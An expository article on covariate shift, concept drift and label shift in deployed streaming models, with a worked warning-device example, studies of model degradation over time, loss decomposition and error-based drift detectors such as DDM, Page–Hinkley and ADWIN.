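# Covariate shift and concept drift in deployed sequential learners: detection, adaptation and the limits of personalised models

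## Deployed sequential learners and the ways their data change

Covariate shift and concept drift are changes in a predictive model's data after training. Under covariate shift, the inputs change. For example, a hospital's patients get older, or a sensor ends up in a warmer room. Under concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a symptom that used to indicate one illness starts to indicate another. Both can raise the error of a model that did well in testing. They need different remedies, and much of the practical difficulty is in telling which has happened.

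Sequential learners are models that make predictions on a stream, which is data that arrives in order, one case or small batch at a time. Their operators may update them along the way. A frozen model is one that nobody updates after deployment.

### What deployment adds

In ordinary training, a developer has a complete, labelled dataset and can shuffle it and go through it as often as needed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual constraints when data arrives as a stream instead: the model sees each case once, has little time and memory for it, and must be ready to predict at any moment. The standard test routine in this literature is prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation, in which the model makes a prediction for each input, receives the true label before the next input arrives, and learns from the pair.

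The true answer to a deployed model's prediction can arrive late or never. The time between a prediction and the arrival of the true answer is called label delay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of banks, which may need weeks to confirm that a card payment was fraudulent. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan, so the model's own decisions determine which of its mistakes the lender can see. A model that wrongly rejects good applicants could look flawless on the loans that remain. Similarly, if the wearer of a warning device heeds a warning and prevents the event, the record shows a false alarm.

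An operator who improves a deployed model in June cannot take back the predictions it made in May. The errors a model makes while it recovers from a change in its data therefore count as much as its accuracy once it has recovered.

A personal model is fitted or tuned to one person's data, while a population model is trained on many people's data and given unchanged to each new user. Spam filtering is a familiar use of personal models because, as *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* points out, what counts as spam differs between users and each user's preferences change over time. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands, are another. A personal model usually has far less training data than a population model, and when that one person's signal changes, there are no other users to offset the effect.

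### Two ways to split a distribution

Let x stand for the input and y for the label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Here P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the other factorisation, P(y) is the proportion of each class, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

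Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Concept drift here means a change in P(y|x) over time. Many authors use the term for any change in P(x, y), so readers need to check which sense a paper uses.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, choose how to factor P(x, y) according to whether x causes y or y causes x. In their account, a customer's behaviour determines the label in card fraud, so P(x)P(y|x) is the natural form, while in diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms, so the natural form is P(y)P(x|y). They restrict covariate shift to problems like fraud, and label shift, which they call "prior probability shift", to problems like diagnosis. This is reasonable, since an epidemic, for example, changes how many people have a disease but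 not the symptoms it produces. Later authors mostly use the equations without the causal condition.

These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so when the class shares change and P(x|y) does not, P(y|x) nearly always changes too. Label shift is therefore strictly a kind of concept drift, though an unusually tractable one because only the class shares have changed. P(x) and P(y|x) can also change together. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that case aside as rare and too hard to solve. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) treats it as common and gives the example of card fraud, where customers spend differently during the holidays while fraudsters change their tactics. It classes the holiday spending as a change in P(y|x) and the new tactics as a change in P(x), but the opposite assignment is also defensible, since new tactics alter which purchases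 signal fraud.

### A warning device

A small example makes the difference between these changes concrete. A device reads a person's signal as low or high, and an event may follow. In the training data 80% of readings are low. The event follows with probability 0.1 after a low reading and 0.6 after a high one. If a missed event and a false warning count equally, the best rule is to warn whenever an event is more likely than not, which here means warning on high. The rule errs when an event follows a low reading or fails to follow a high one:

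$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

Suppose the share of the person's readings that are high rises to 60%, while the probability of an event after each kind of reading stays the same. This covariate shift raises the error by three quarters, to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. The rule is still the best one, because an event remains more likely than not after a high reading and unlikely after a low one. Retraining on any amount of new data would therefore return the same rule. The error rises because high readings, which are harder to predict from, are now more common. No adaptation can remove that loss, and only further information, such as readings from a second sensor, could reduce it.

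Suppose instead that 20% of readings are high, as in training, but the event probability after a high reading falls to 0.2. This is concept drift. The frozen rule, which warns on high readings, now has an error of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. Never warning would halve the error to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, because the device would err only when an event occurred. The frozen rule has got worse even though prediction has become easier, with the lowest achievable error falling from 0.16 in training to 0.12. Someone monitoring only the readings would not notice the change, because one in five is still high. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that, without labels, only changes that affect P(x) are detectable.

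Error alone is a poor guide too, because it rises further under the covariate shift, which needs no new rule, than under the concept drift, which does. *What Changed?* (2026) finds the same confusion in the two main families of drift detectors, which raise an alarm when recent data or errors differ enough from earlier ones. Detectors that track errors treat every alarm as a change in P(y|x), while those that track inputs miss any change confined to P(y|x). The paper also warns that retraining when only the inputs have changed wastes labels and can spoil a model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

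Label shift can also lower a frozen rule's error even as the rule stops being the best one. The training figures imply that the signal is high before 60% of events and on 10% of the occasions when no event follows. If those two rates stay the same but events fall from 20% of cases to 10%, the probability of an event after a high reading drops to 0.4. Warning on high readings then gives an error of 0.13, which is lower than in training, but never warning would give 0.10.

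| Situation | Share of high readings | Event after low | Event after high | Error, warning on high | Error, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Covariate shift | 60% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Concept drift | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Label shift | 15% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Throughout the label shift, the device still catches 60% of events and stays silent on 90% of the occasions without one. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring these two rates (recall and specificity) because a change in class shares alone does not affect them.

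*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that a change in P(x) alone may need no handling. That is true for this device, because its rule already gives the correct answer for both readings, but a learned rule may be wrong for one of them. Suppose a learner has only 50 training readings, of which ten are high. There is about a 17% chance that events followed four or fewer of those ten, in which case the learner would conclude that it should never warn. On data like the training data, this mistake raises the error only from 0.16, the lowest possible, to 0.20. Once 60% of readings are high, it raises the error from 0.28 to 0.40, and new labels would correct the mistake. Cossu and colleagues call this a zoom-in drift, in which inputs concentrate in a region where the model had too little training data to learn properly. They distinguish it from an expansionary drift, in which inputs come from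 a region absent from the training data.

Whether a drift calls for a new rule also depends on how bad each error is. The example weights the two errors equally, but if missing an event is more than four times as bad as a false warning, warning on high stays the right policy even when the event probability has fallen to 0.2.

The arithmetic of concept drift also applies to differences between users. Suppose the 0.6 probability of an event after a high reading is an average over many users with equally many high readings. Half of them have an event after 90% of those readings, and the other half after 30%. The population model warns every user after a high reading. For users with the 30% rate, that rule was wrong before anything changed, and a personal model could have distinguished the two groups.

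### Where the terms come from

The term "concept drift" comes from machine learning, and "covariate shift" from statistics. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, described concept drift as a change in the definition of the thing to be learned. Their example was a fox whose prey changes colour with the seasons. Their program, STAGGER, learned from one object at a time which objects belonged to a category, while the experimenters changed the definition from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". Its performance dropped at each change and then recovered, more slowly when it had trained for over four times as long on the old definition. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced such changes to circumstances the learner cannot see, such as the season when the task is to predict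 the weather. Their programs fitted only a window of recent examples and stored old descriptions in case an old context came back. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had in mind sample surveys, where the people in the sample differ from the population at large. The paper corrects for this difference by weighting each observation by the ratio of the population density to the sample density at that input.

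Hidden context complicates the definitions, because whether a change is covariate shift or concept drift depends partly on which variables were measured. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients, in data that do not record how sick anyone is. If severe illness becomes more common, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, although the treatment works as well as before. With these data the change is concept drift, but it would be covariate shift if the data included severity.

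Researchers have not agreed on names for these changes. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define concept drift as any change in the distribution that generates the data. Authors who use this broad definition usually call a change in P(y|x) "real drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift". "Population drift" is more confusing, because Moreno-Torres and colleagues record it as another name for covariate shift, while *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists it among the names for a change in P(y|x). In at least one published definition of covariate shift, P(y|x) changes. Readers therefore need to check the equation behind a claim that a method "handles concept drift" to know which change it refers to.

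### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Changes differ in speed as well as in kind. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats a drift as having a start point and an end point in the stream. In an abrupt change, these points are within a few observations of each other. For example, the wearer of the device might switch to a new sensor, and from the next reading on, a high reading means 0.2 instead of 0.6.

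*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes two forms of slower change. In gradual change, narrowly defined, the old and new relations coexist for a while, so a high reading means a 0.6 probability of an event on some days and 0.2 on others, and the 0.2 days become more common. In incremental change, the probability slides from 0.6 through 0.5 and 0.4 down to 0.2. ("Gradual" often covers both when the contrast is with abrupt change.) Halfway through, weekly averages could be identical, with events after 40% of high readings in both cases, but the right response differs. If the probability has slid to 0.4, the device should already have stopped warning, whereas if the days alternate, warnings are still worthwhile on the 0.6 days, provided the device has some way to identify those days.

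Recurring change brings back a relation that held before, for example with the seasons. A learner that kept its description of that relation can reuse it instead of learning it again from new labels.

A single odd reading is noise, not drift, but telling noise from the start of a drift takes data, and even an abrupt change may not be visible. If one reading in five is high, only about ten of every fifty readings help show whether a change has occurred. An event would have followed about six of those ten before the change, compared with about two after it.

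*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) observes that informal definitions of "abrupt" drift also assume a stable period before and after the change. Small jumps that follow one another closely enough cannot sensibly be distinguished from continuous drift.

Some such restriction is unavoidable, because no learner can follow arbitrary change. If the right answer flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every case, past data are worthless. Widmer and Kubat summarise what Helmbold and Long proved in 1994 about milder conditions. Let Δ be the probability that two successive versions of the correct rule disagree on a random case, and ε the highest acceptable chance of misclassifying the next one. Helmbold and Long's algorithm copes with drift up to

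$$\Delta \le \frac{c\,\varepsilon^{2}}{d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

where c is a constant and d measures how flexible the family of candidate rules is. A window whose length grows in proportion to (d/ε) log(1/ε) is enough. Halving the acceptable error thus more than doubles the window and cuts the tolerable drift to less than a quarter. The device's concept drift, if abrupt, lies outside the slow steady change this result concerns: the old and new best rules disagree on every high reading, so Δ jumps to 0.2 in a single step. Widmer and Kubat allowed jumps of any size in their own programs, and paid for it by assuming quiet stretches between the jumps and accepting high error for a while after each one.

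## Measuring how much a model loses over time

Before choosing a remedy, an operator who suspects that a model has gone out of date needs to know how much accuracy it has lost and how much of that loss a newer model would recover. The two figures can differ widely. The warning device lost more accuracy to covariate shift than to concept drift, but a new rule could recover only the loss from concept drift. The first figure comes from the device's record of errors, while the second requires fitting a new model and running it on the same cases.

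### Splitting by time and comparing with a newer model

The test data must come from a later period than the training data. A random split puts cases from the same weeks on both sides, so it doesn't measure how the model will do in a later period. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* shows how large the difference can be. Its model for predicting antibiotic resistance reached an AUC of 0.924 on cases from 2020 to 2023 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, but only 0.586 on cases from 2024. (AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The 2024 set had only 60 cases, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.695, is far below the cross-validated figure. *Understanding the Limits of Deep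 Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites the TabReD benchmark for the view that all tabular data is inherently temporal and for the recommendation to split by date, above all in industrial applications.

The next step is to freeze the model and score it period by period. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, do this for every possible training date at once and arrange the results in a "drift matrix":

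$$M_{ij} = \text{performance on period } j \text{ of a model trained on all data up to period } i$$

They hold back 30% of each period for testing, so that a model's score on its own period is a fair baseline. Each row of the matrix follows one frozen model as it ages. This is the performance the operator sees, but it mixes the model's ageing with changes in how hard the cases are. Each column removes the effect of case difficulty by comparing models of different ages on the same cases.

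A model's score can rise over time and still be lower than retraining would have made it. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 had an AUC of 0.860 on its training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. A model retrained every six months averaged 0.893 over the same years, so the original model's improvement hid a loss relative to the retrained one.

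A newer model may also perform better simply because it has more training data. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reduces this problem by training each model on a single admission year and testing every model on Hong Kong patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with data from 2008 and 0.878 with data from 2017, a difference of less than 0.03 over nine years. Data from 2013 gave the highest AUC, 0.881.

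A forecast of the next model may be no better a yardstick than the latest refitted model. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried averaging the parameters of past models and extrapolating their trend, but no method consistently beat the latest model on tasks from news summarisation to satellite images.

### Test-then-train scores and trivial baselines

Test-then-train evaluation automatically preserves time order and tests the learner on every case. But it scores the learner together with its updates, so an operator who wants to know what the updates contribute has to compare it with a frozen copy run on the same stream.

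The measured error also depends on which cases are averaged. Suppose a learner errs on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and then, after an abrupt change, on 30% of the next 500. Its average error is about 11% over all the cases but 30% over the latest 500.

When neighbouring labels tend to match, a low error rate can be misleading. In the device's training data, an event follows 20% of readings. Suppose these events come in runs that last ten readings on average. A rule that ignores the signal and repeats the last label is then wrong only when a run starts or ends, which is on 4% of readings. The best rule based on the signal alone is wrong on 16%. But repeating the last label is useless for a warning device, because it never predicts the first event of a run.

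A learner that updates after every label can drift into the same behaviour without anyone intending it, since a model fitted to the last few cases largely reproduces their labels. It will appear to adapt very well. The safeguard is to score two trivial rules on the same stream, one that always predicts the commonest class and one that repeats the last label, and to report the model's error relative to the better of them:

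$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the best trivial rule}}$$

A learner with 95% accuracy on this stream has a skill of 1 − 0.05/0.04 = −0.25, so it does worse than repeating the previous label. The comparison must also account for label delay. If labels arrive ten readings late, repeating the latest known label is wrong on about 24% of readings, so never warning, which is wrong on 20%, is the better baseline.

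### A study of five school years

Knowledge-tracing models predict whether a student will get the next question right, given the student's answers so far. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) measured how the performance of five such models changed on an online learning platform between the school years 2019–20 and 2023–24. The busiest year had over twenty times as much data as the quietest, so they drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each year. They trained each model separately on each sample, then tested it on the other nine from that year and on one from each later year.

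The table gives the straight lines that they fitted to the results.

| Model | Basis of its predictions | AUC in its own year | AUC lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | An estimate of whether the student has mastered each skill | 0.842 | 0.010 |
| Performance factors analysis | Counts of right and wrong answers on each skill | 0.729 | 0.015 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | A recurrent neural network | 0.743 | 0.020 |
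| Self-attentive, by skill | A network that weighs all recent answers, identified by skill | 0.879 | 0.028 |
| Self-attentive, by exercise | The same, identified by individual exercise | 0.921 | 0.049 |

On these lines, both self-attentive models start ahead of the Bayesian model and fall behind it after about two years. A platform that refits every summer would do best with the exercise-level model, while one that might not refit for four years would do better with the Bayesian model, the oldest and simplest method in the table. The exercise-level model lost about 0.17 in total. The paper reports the Bayesian model's loss inconsistently, as about 0.03 in one place and at least 0.05 in another.

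Size alone does not explain the ranking, because the recurrent network has nearly three times as many parameters as the skill-level attention model, yet its performance declined more slowly. Lee and colleagues suspect that attention picks up long-range patterns in the order of a year's curriculum that no longer hold in the next year's. They also suggest that the simpler models may stop getting worse after three or four years. The evidence for this is weak, since only one pair of school years in the data is four years apart, and the pandemic closed schools during the earlier year.

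### Losses in other fields

Hospital models' calibration can deteriorate more than their ranking of patients. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that a frozen model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while that of a model retrained weekly fell from 0.851 to 0.838. Weekly retraining therefore prevented about three quarters of the loss. Over the same period, the frozen model's error in predicting daily bed numbers nearly quadrupled, from 2.7 to 10.6, as it increasingly underestimated the risk for patients most likely to be admitted, while the weekly model's error fell. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have missed most of the deterioration.

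Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared two approaches using a dataset of 1.35 million loans. A model trained on loans issued before 2010 had a mean AUC of 0.608 on loans issued from 2010 to 2018, compared with 0.661 for a model refitted each year on the previous three years' loans. The gap probably overstates what a lender could gain from refitting. The 2015 model, for example, learned from the outcomes of loans issued up to the end of 2014, but in January 2015 a lender would not have known which of those borrowers would default.

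Refitting recovered much less in a fraud-detection experiment in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026). Over four periods, the frozen model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained model scored 0.30 in the first period and 0.22 in the last, so most of the decline occurred even with retraining. The models were isolation forests, which flag unusual transactions without using labels, so retraining could not teach them what fraud now looked like. A model trained on confirmed frauds might have recovered more.

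Some models end up worse than chance. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted which questions on Stack Exchange forums would attract attention. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, models trained before the centre reorganised its staffing scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the final phase of the data, so they tended to rank the calls in reverse order. Models trained on a later phase scored 0.72 to 0.77.

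Other frozen models lose almost no performance over time. *A Machine Learning Approach for Estimating Person Counts Using Anonymous WiFi Data* found no upward trend in error over four months of counting people in a university library, and the estimates were off by eight to ten people on average throughout. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a frozen score that had been fitted to a 2015 survey. Its AUC was 0.859 in 2015 and stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 in four later surveys up to 2023.

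The size of a loss also depends on the model's starting point. The Wild-Time benchmark of 2022 reported a loss of roughly 20% when models classified scientific papers from later years. On a related task with seven subject categories, Holzinger and Colletti found that most models lost only about three points of AUC. The two studies used different measures and different models. Holzinger and Colletti built all of theirs on language models that other groups had already trained on large bodies of text. This may understate the loss, because the main one, RoBERTa, dates from 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2005" on top of it had indirect access to later language.

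Holzinger and Colletti also warn that the models with the best scores at training time often lose accuracy fastest. On a century of American school portraits, where the task was to tell boys from girls, convolutional networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 79% on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure lost half as much, but only from 69% to 62%, so the convolutional networks were still much the better choice for an average future year. The choice between models should depend on their accuracy over the period until the next refit, and the rate of loss matters only through its effect on that accuracy.

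### Splitting the loss between inputs and P(y|x)

None of these measurements shows what kind of change caused the loss. The knowledge-tracing paper has "concept drift" in its title, but the number of students on the platform fell from 437,500 in its busiest year to 50,896 in the last, so the inputs may well have changed too.

The suicide-screening surveys give a simple example of how to split a change in average risk between covariate shift and concept drift. The share of respondents who reported an attempt was 0.34 percentage points higher in 2019 than in 2015. The frozen score, applied to the 2019 respondents, predicted a rise of 1.10 points because their answers to the other questions had changed. The remaining −0.76 points reflect a change in P(y|x), which offset most of the predicted rise.

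Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the loss itself. Let R_old(x) be the model's expected error at input x under the old relation between inputs and labels, and R_new(x) its expected error under the new one. The two are comparable only at inputs that occur in both periods. The method therefore defines a shared distribution S, which is high where the old density p(x) and the new density q(x) are both high:

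$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The rise in error then divides into three parts:

$$E_{new}[R_{new}] - E_{old}[R_{old}] = \big(E_S[R_{old}] - E_{old}[R_{old}]\big) + E_S[R_{new} - R_{old}] + \big(E_{new}[R_{new}] - E_S[R_{new}]\big)$$

The first part of the performance loss is large when familiar but difficult inputs have become more common. The second is the effect of the change in P(y|x). The third is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

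Suppose both of the device's changes happen together: high readings rise from 20% to 60%, and the probability of an event after one falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The frozen rule's error climbs from 0.16 to 0.52. The formula gives a shared distribution with 36% high readings, on which the rule's error is 0.208 under the old relation and 0.352 under the new one. The three parts are therefore

$$0.36 = 0.048 + 0.144 + 0.168$$

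and the change in P(y|x) accounts for 40% of the loss.

The densities are unknown in practice, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. When the two sets are the same size, each case is weighted by the estimated probability that it belongs to the other set. The weighted average errors on the old and new sets estimate the two middle quantities, E_S[R_old] and E_S[R_new]. This method needs some labels from the new period, though often fewer than training a new model would.

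Retraining would recover the entire loss, not just the 40%, because the best rule for the device is now never to warn, which has an error of 0.16. The 40% also depends on the mix of inputs used to measure the change in P(y|x), which any split of the loss has to choose. The same fall in event probability adds 0.08 to the error if one in five readings is high, and 0.24 if three in five are.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this method to build WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data described in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most prevalent kind. But nearly all of their comparisons are between places, such as California and Puerto Rico. Only one of the seven main settings in the 2023 version is a comparison over time. The task was to predict who in New York had public health insurance, in 2010 and then in 2017, and the change in inputs mattered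 more than the change in P(y|x). The study is therefore weak evidence about what usually happens to a model used in one place over time.

### What the split implies for the remedy

Cai and colleagues tested the link between diagnosis and remedy on the task of predicting from US census data whether a person had a job. They created each problem deliberately, so they knew the right answer.

- When the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, the first part of the loss was large. Reweighting the old data to match the general population raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.
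- When the training data contained nobody over 25, the third part dominated. There were no older people to reweight, and training on more data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.
- When a model trained in West Virginia without information on education moved to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, its accuracy was 61%, and the second part was large. Adding education to the West Virginia data and refitting raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, with no new training labels from there.

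The Maryland case is the hidden-severity problem that Barboza and colleagues describe, with education as the missing variable. It shows that old data can still be useful even when the P(y|x) part is large. Similarly, in the call centre's data, which shifted over time, adding operational measures to the old training data raised one type of model's AUC on the final phase from below 0.4 to 0.715, although another type reached only 0.549. Finding the right variable requires knowledge of the particular change. In Wang and colleagues' data, adding English proficiency helped a Californian income model considerably in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota.

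If no such variable is available, a change in P(y|x) calls for new labels, and the split can help decide where to collect them. Wang and colleagues found that the groups of people whose P(y|x) differed most between California and Puerto Rico included graduates in business and education jobs. Adding 250 labelled cases from those groups improved the models more than adding 250 chosen at random.

A remedy aimed at the wrong part of the loss can reduce that part while another grows, leaving the total unchanged. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains an image classifier to find features that look alike in old and new satellite pictures. The method reduced the loss due to changed inputs, but the relation between those features and the correct labels became less stable, and the classifier did no better on the new pictures than one trained in the ordinary way.

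## Detecting change and retraining when labels arrive

A drift matrix measures a loss after it has happened. An operator also needs to notice a change while the model is running, then decide whether to refit it and on which data. When true labels arrive, the model's record of errors is the most direct signal of a change.

That record is noisy. At its normal error rate of 0.16, the warning device makes 12 or more errors in about one in ten stretches of 50 cases, an observed error rate of at least 0.24. An error-based detector is a rule for deciding when a rise is too large to attribute to chance.

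### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM). Let p_i be the share of the first i labelled cases that the model got wrong, and s_i the standard deviation of that share, √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and compares every later value with them:

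$$p_i+s_i \ge p_{min}+2s_{min}\ \text{(warning)} \qquad p_i+s_i \ge p_{min}+3s_{min}\ \text{(alarm)}$$

After an alarm, the learner discards the old model and trains a new one on the cases seen since the warning. If the error falls after a warning without reaching the alarm level, the learner keeps the old model.

Suppose the device's error stands at 0.16, its lowest point, after 400 labelled cases. Then s_min is 0.018, the warning level is about 0.197 and the alarm level about 0.215. Now the covariate shift raises the error to 0.28. Because p_i averages over all cases since the start, it climbs slowly. After n more cases it is, on average,

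$$p = \frac{64 + 0.28\,n}{400+n}$$

DDM's warning comes after about 76 more labelled cases and its alarm after about 190. Retraining would not help here, because warning on high readings is still the best rule. The concept drift raises the error only to 0.24, which a new rule would halve, and the alarm then takes about 420 cases. By that time the old rule has made about 50 more errors than the best rule would have. Under the label shift the error falls to 0.13, so DDM raises no alarm, although a rule that never warns would make fewer errors.

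A long stable history makes DDM even slower. If the error had been 0.16 for 4,000 cases instead of 400, DDM would take about 430 cases instead of 190 to detect the rise to 0.28, because the old cases would dominate the average. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes two variants. RDDM drops older cases from the average. EDDM tracks the number of cases between errors, which makes it better at detecting gradual change but more prone to false alarms in noisy data.

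Gama and colleagues tested DDM on simulated streams and on electricity prices in New South Wales. On one simulated stream, where the correct answers reversed, DDM cut a decision tree's final error from 0.49 to 0.08. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, gained much less and ended slightly worse on three of the eight streams. On the electricity data, DDM selected roughly the latest 3,500 of 45,000 cases for training. A tree trained on those cases had an error of 0.199 over the final week, compared with 0.235 for one trained on all the earlier data. On the final day its error was 0.104, compared with 0.125 for a tree trained on the last year, a difference of only one error in 48 cases.

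The Page–Hinkley test, named after E. S. Page and David Hinkley, adds up the excess of recent errors over their usual level. Let e_i be 1 if the model gets case i wrong and 0 otherwise, and let ē_i be the mean error up to that point. The test tracks

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(e_i - \bar e_i - \delta\right)$$

and raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a threshold λ. The allowance δ makes the sum drift downwards while the error is normal, so that small excesses cancel out.

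With δ = 0.02, λ = 10 and the mean fixed at 0.16 for simplicity, a rise to 0.28 adds 0.10 per case on average, and the alarm comes after about 100 cases. A rise to 0.24 takes about 170. These settings would produce a false alarm every few thousand cases. Doubling λ doubles the delays but makes false alarms around twenty times rarer.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a method that Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries different ways of cutting it into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁. If the mean errors of the two parts differ by more than

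$$\varepsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

When ADWIN detects a change, it raises an alarm and cuts off the older part of its window, so the window grows while the error is steady and shrinks after a change. The parameter δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false cut at each step. To save memory, ADWIN stores totals for blocks of cases and checks possible cuts only between blocks.

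The formula makes few assumptions about the errors, so it is conservative. With δ = 0.002, if the device has run for only 400 cases at an error rate of 0.16, a rise to 0.28 never triggers a cut, because with so few old cases ε_cut stays above 0.12 however many new ones arrive. After 4,000 old cases, the same rise triggers a cut about 650 cases after the change. A long history therefore helps ADWIN detect a change but slows DDM. Software often uses a version of the formula that includes the variance of the errors, so delays in practice differ.

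### What label delay adds

All these delays count labelled cases, so error-based detectors are slower when labels are late and useless when none arrive.

If the device's labels arrive 1,000 cases late, DDM's alarm for the concept drift comes about 1,420 cases after the change instead of 420. By then the old rule has made about 170 avoidable errors, 120 of them because of the delay. No detector can prevent those 120, because errors caused by the change can't be observed until the first affected labels arrive.

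The delay also matters after the alarm, because the first labels to arrive after the operator installs a new model belong to the old model's predictions. If the operator restarts the detector at once and feeds it those errors, it will still be measuring the old model. *When Does Oversampling Help?* describes the bookkeeping needed to handle this. The learner keeps a queue of cases awaiting labels, each with the prediction made when the case arrived, and the evaluation scores that prediction. A newer model can revise predictions still in the queue, but this helps only if someone can still act on them, for example by blocking a payment.

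*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) handles delayed labels by running anything that depends on accuracy as of the latest labels, while checking inputs in the present. A broken sensor can therefore trigger an alarm before any labels arrive, but a change confined to P(y|x) cannot.

### How much recent data to use

The learner needs a rule for how much past data to fit, whether or not a detector is running. A short window of recent data gives noisy estimates, while a long one includes out-of-date cases. A simple estimation problem shows how to balance noise against staleness.

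Suppose the true mean of some quantity moves by d with each case, and each observation has noise with standard deviation s. Someone estimates the current mean by averaging the last n cases. The noise contributes s²/n to the expected squared error. The cases are on average about n/2 steps old, so the estimate lags by dn/2. Together these give

$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{d^2n^2}{4}$$

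Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best window:

$$-\frac{s^2}{n^2}+\frac{d^2 n}{2}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\left(\frac{2s^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 27 cases and gives a squared error of about 0.055. A window four times as long raises the error to 0.30, and one a quarter as long raises it to about 0.15. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and its error is four times as high.

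Label delay makes this much worse, because labels that arrive L cases late increase the lag to d(n/2 + L). With a delay of only 50 cases, the best window in the example shrinks to about 13 and the squared error rises to 0.40, roughly seven times the error without delay. Most of that error comes from the delay, and no window length can remove it.

A learner can also forget gradually, by giving each case less weight as it ages. An exponentially weighted average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. With a fraction of 0.07, it has about the same noise and lag as the 27-case window. How fast the learner forgets therefore matters more than whether it uses a window or fading weights.

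The formula assumes steady drift. After an abrupt change, the best training set is all the data since the change, so the ideal window starts short and grows. A fixed window is too long just after the change and, if the new relation lasts, eventually too short.

### Resets and ensembles

A reset discards the old model and trains a new one on recent cases. It works well if the alarm is genuine and enough new data has arrived. In the device's concept drift, DDM's warning comes after about 134 cases and its alarm after about 420, so the new model trains on the nearly 290 cases in between. About 57 of these are high readings, which is ample for the model to learn to stop warning. A model with hundreds of inputs would need far more data.

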